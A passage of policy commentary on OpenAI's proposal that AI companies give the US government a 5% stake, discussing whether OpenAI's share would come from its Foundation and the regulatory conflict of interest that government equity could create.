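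OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not made clear whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from existing holders, such as the Foundation. If it all came from the Foundation, OpenAI would be sharing wealth it had already set aside for the public. The Foundation would lose about a fifth of its holding, and other shareholders would lose nothing.

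A government with shares in developers would have a financial reason not to regulate them strictly. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at its latest valuation. That is a small sum for a government that spends trillions of dollars a year, so the conflict of interest would probably be much milder than the Foundation's. The conflict would grow if AI companies came to earn a large part of the world's income, which is also when the public would most need a regulator willing to stop them.
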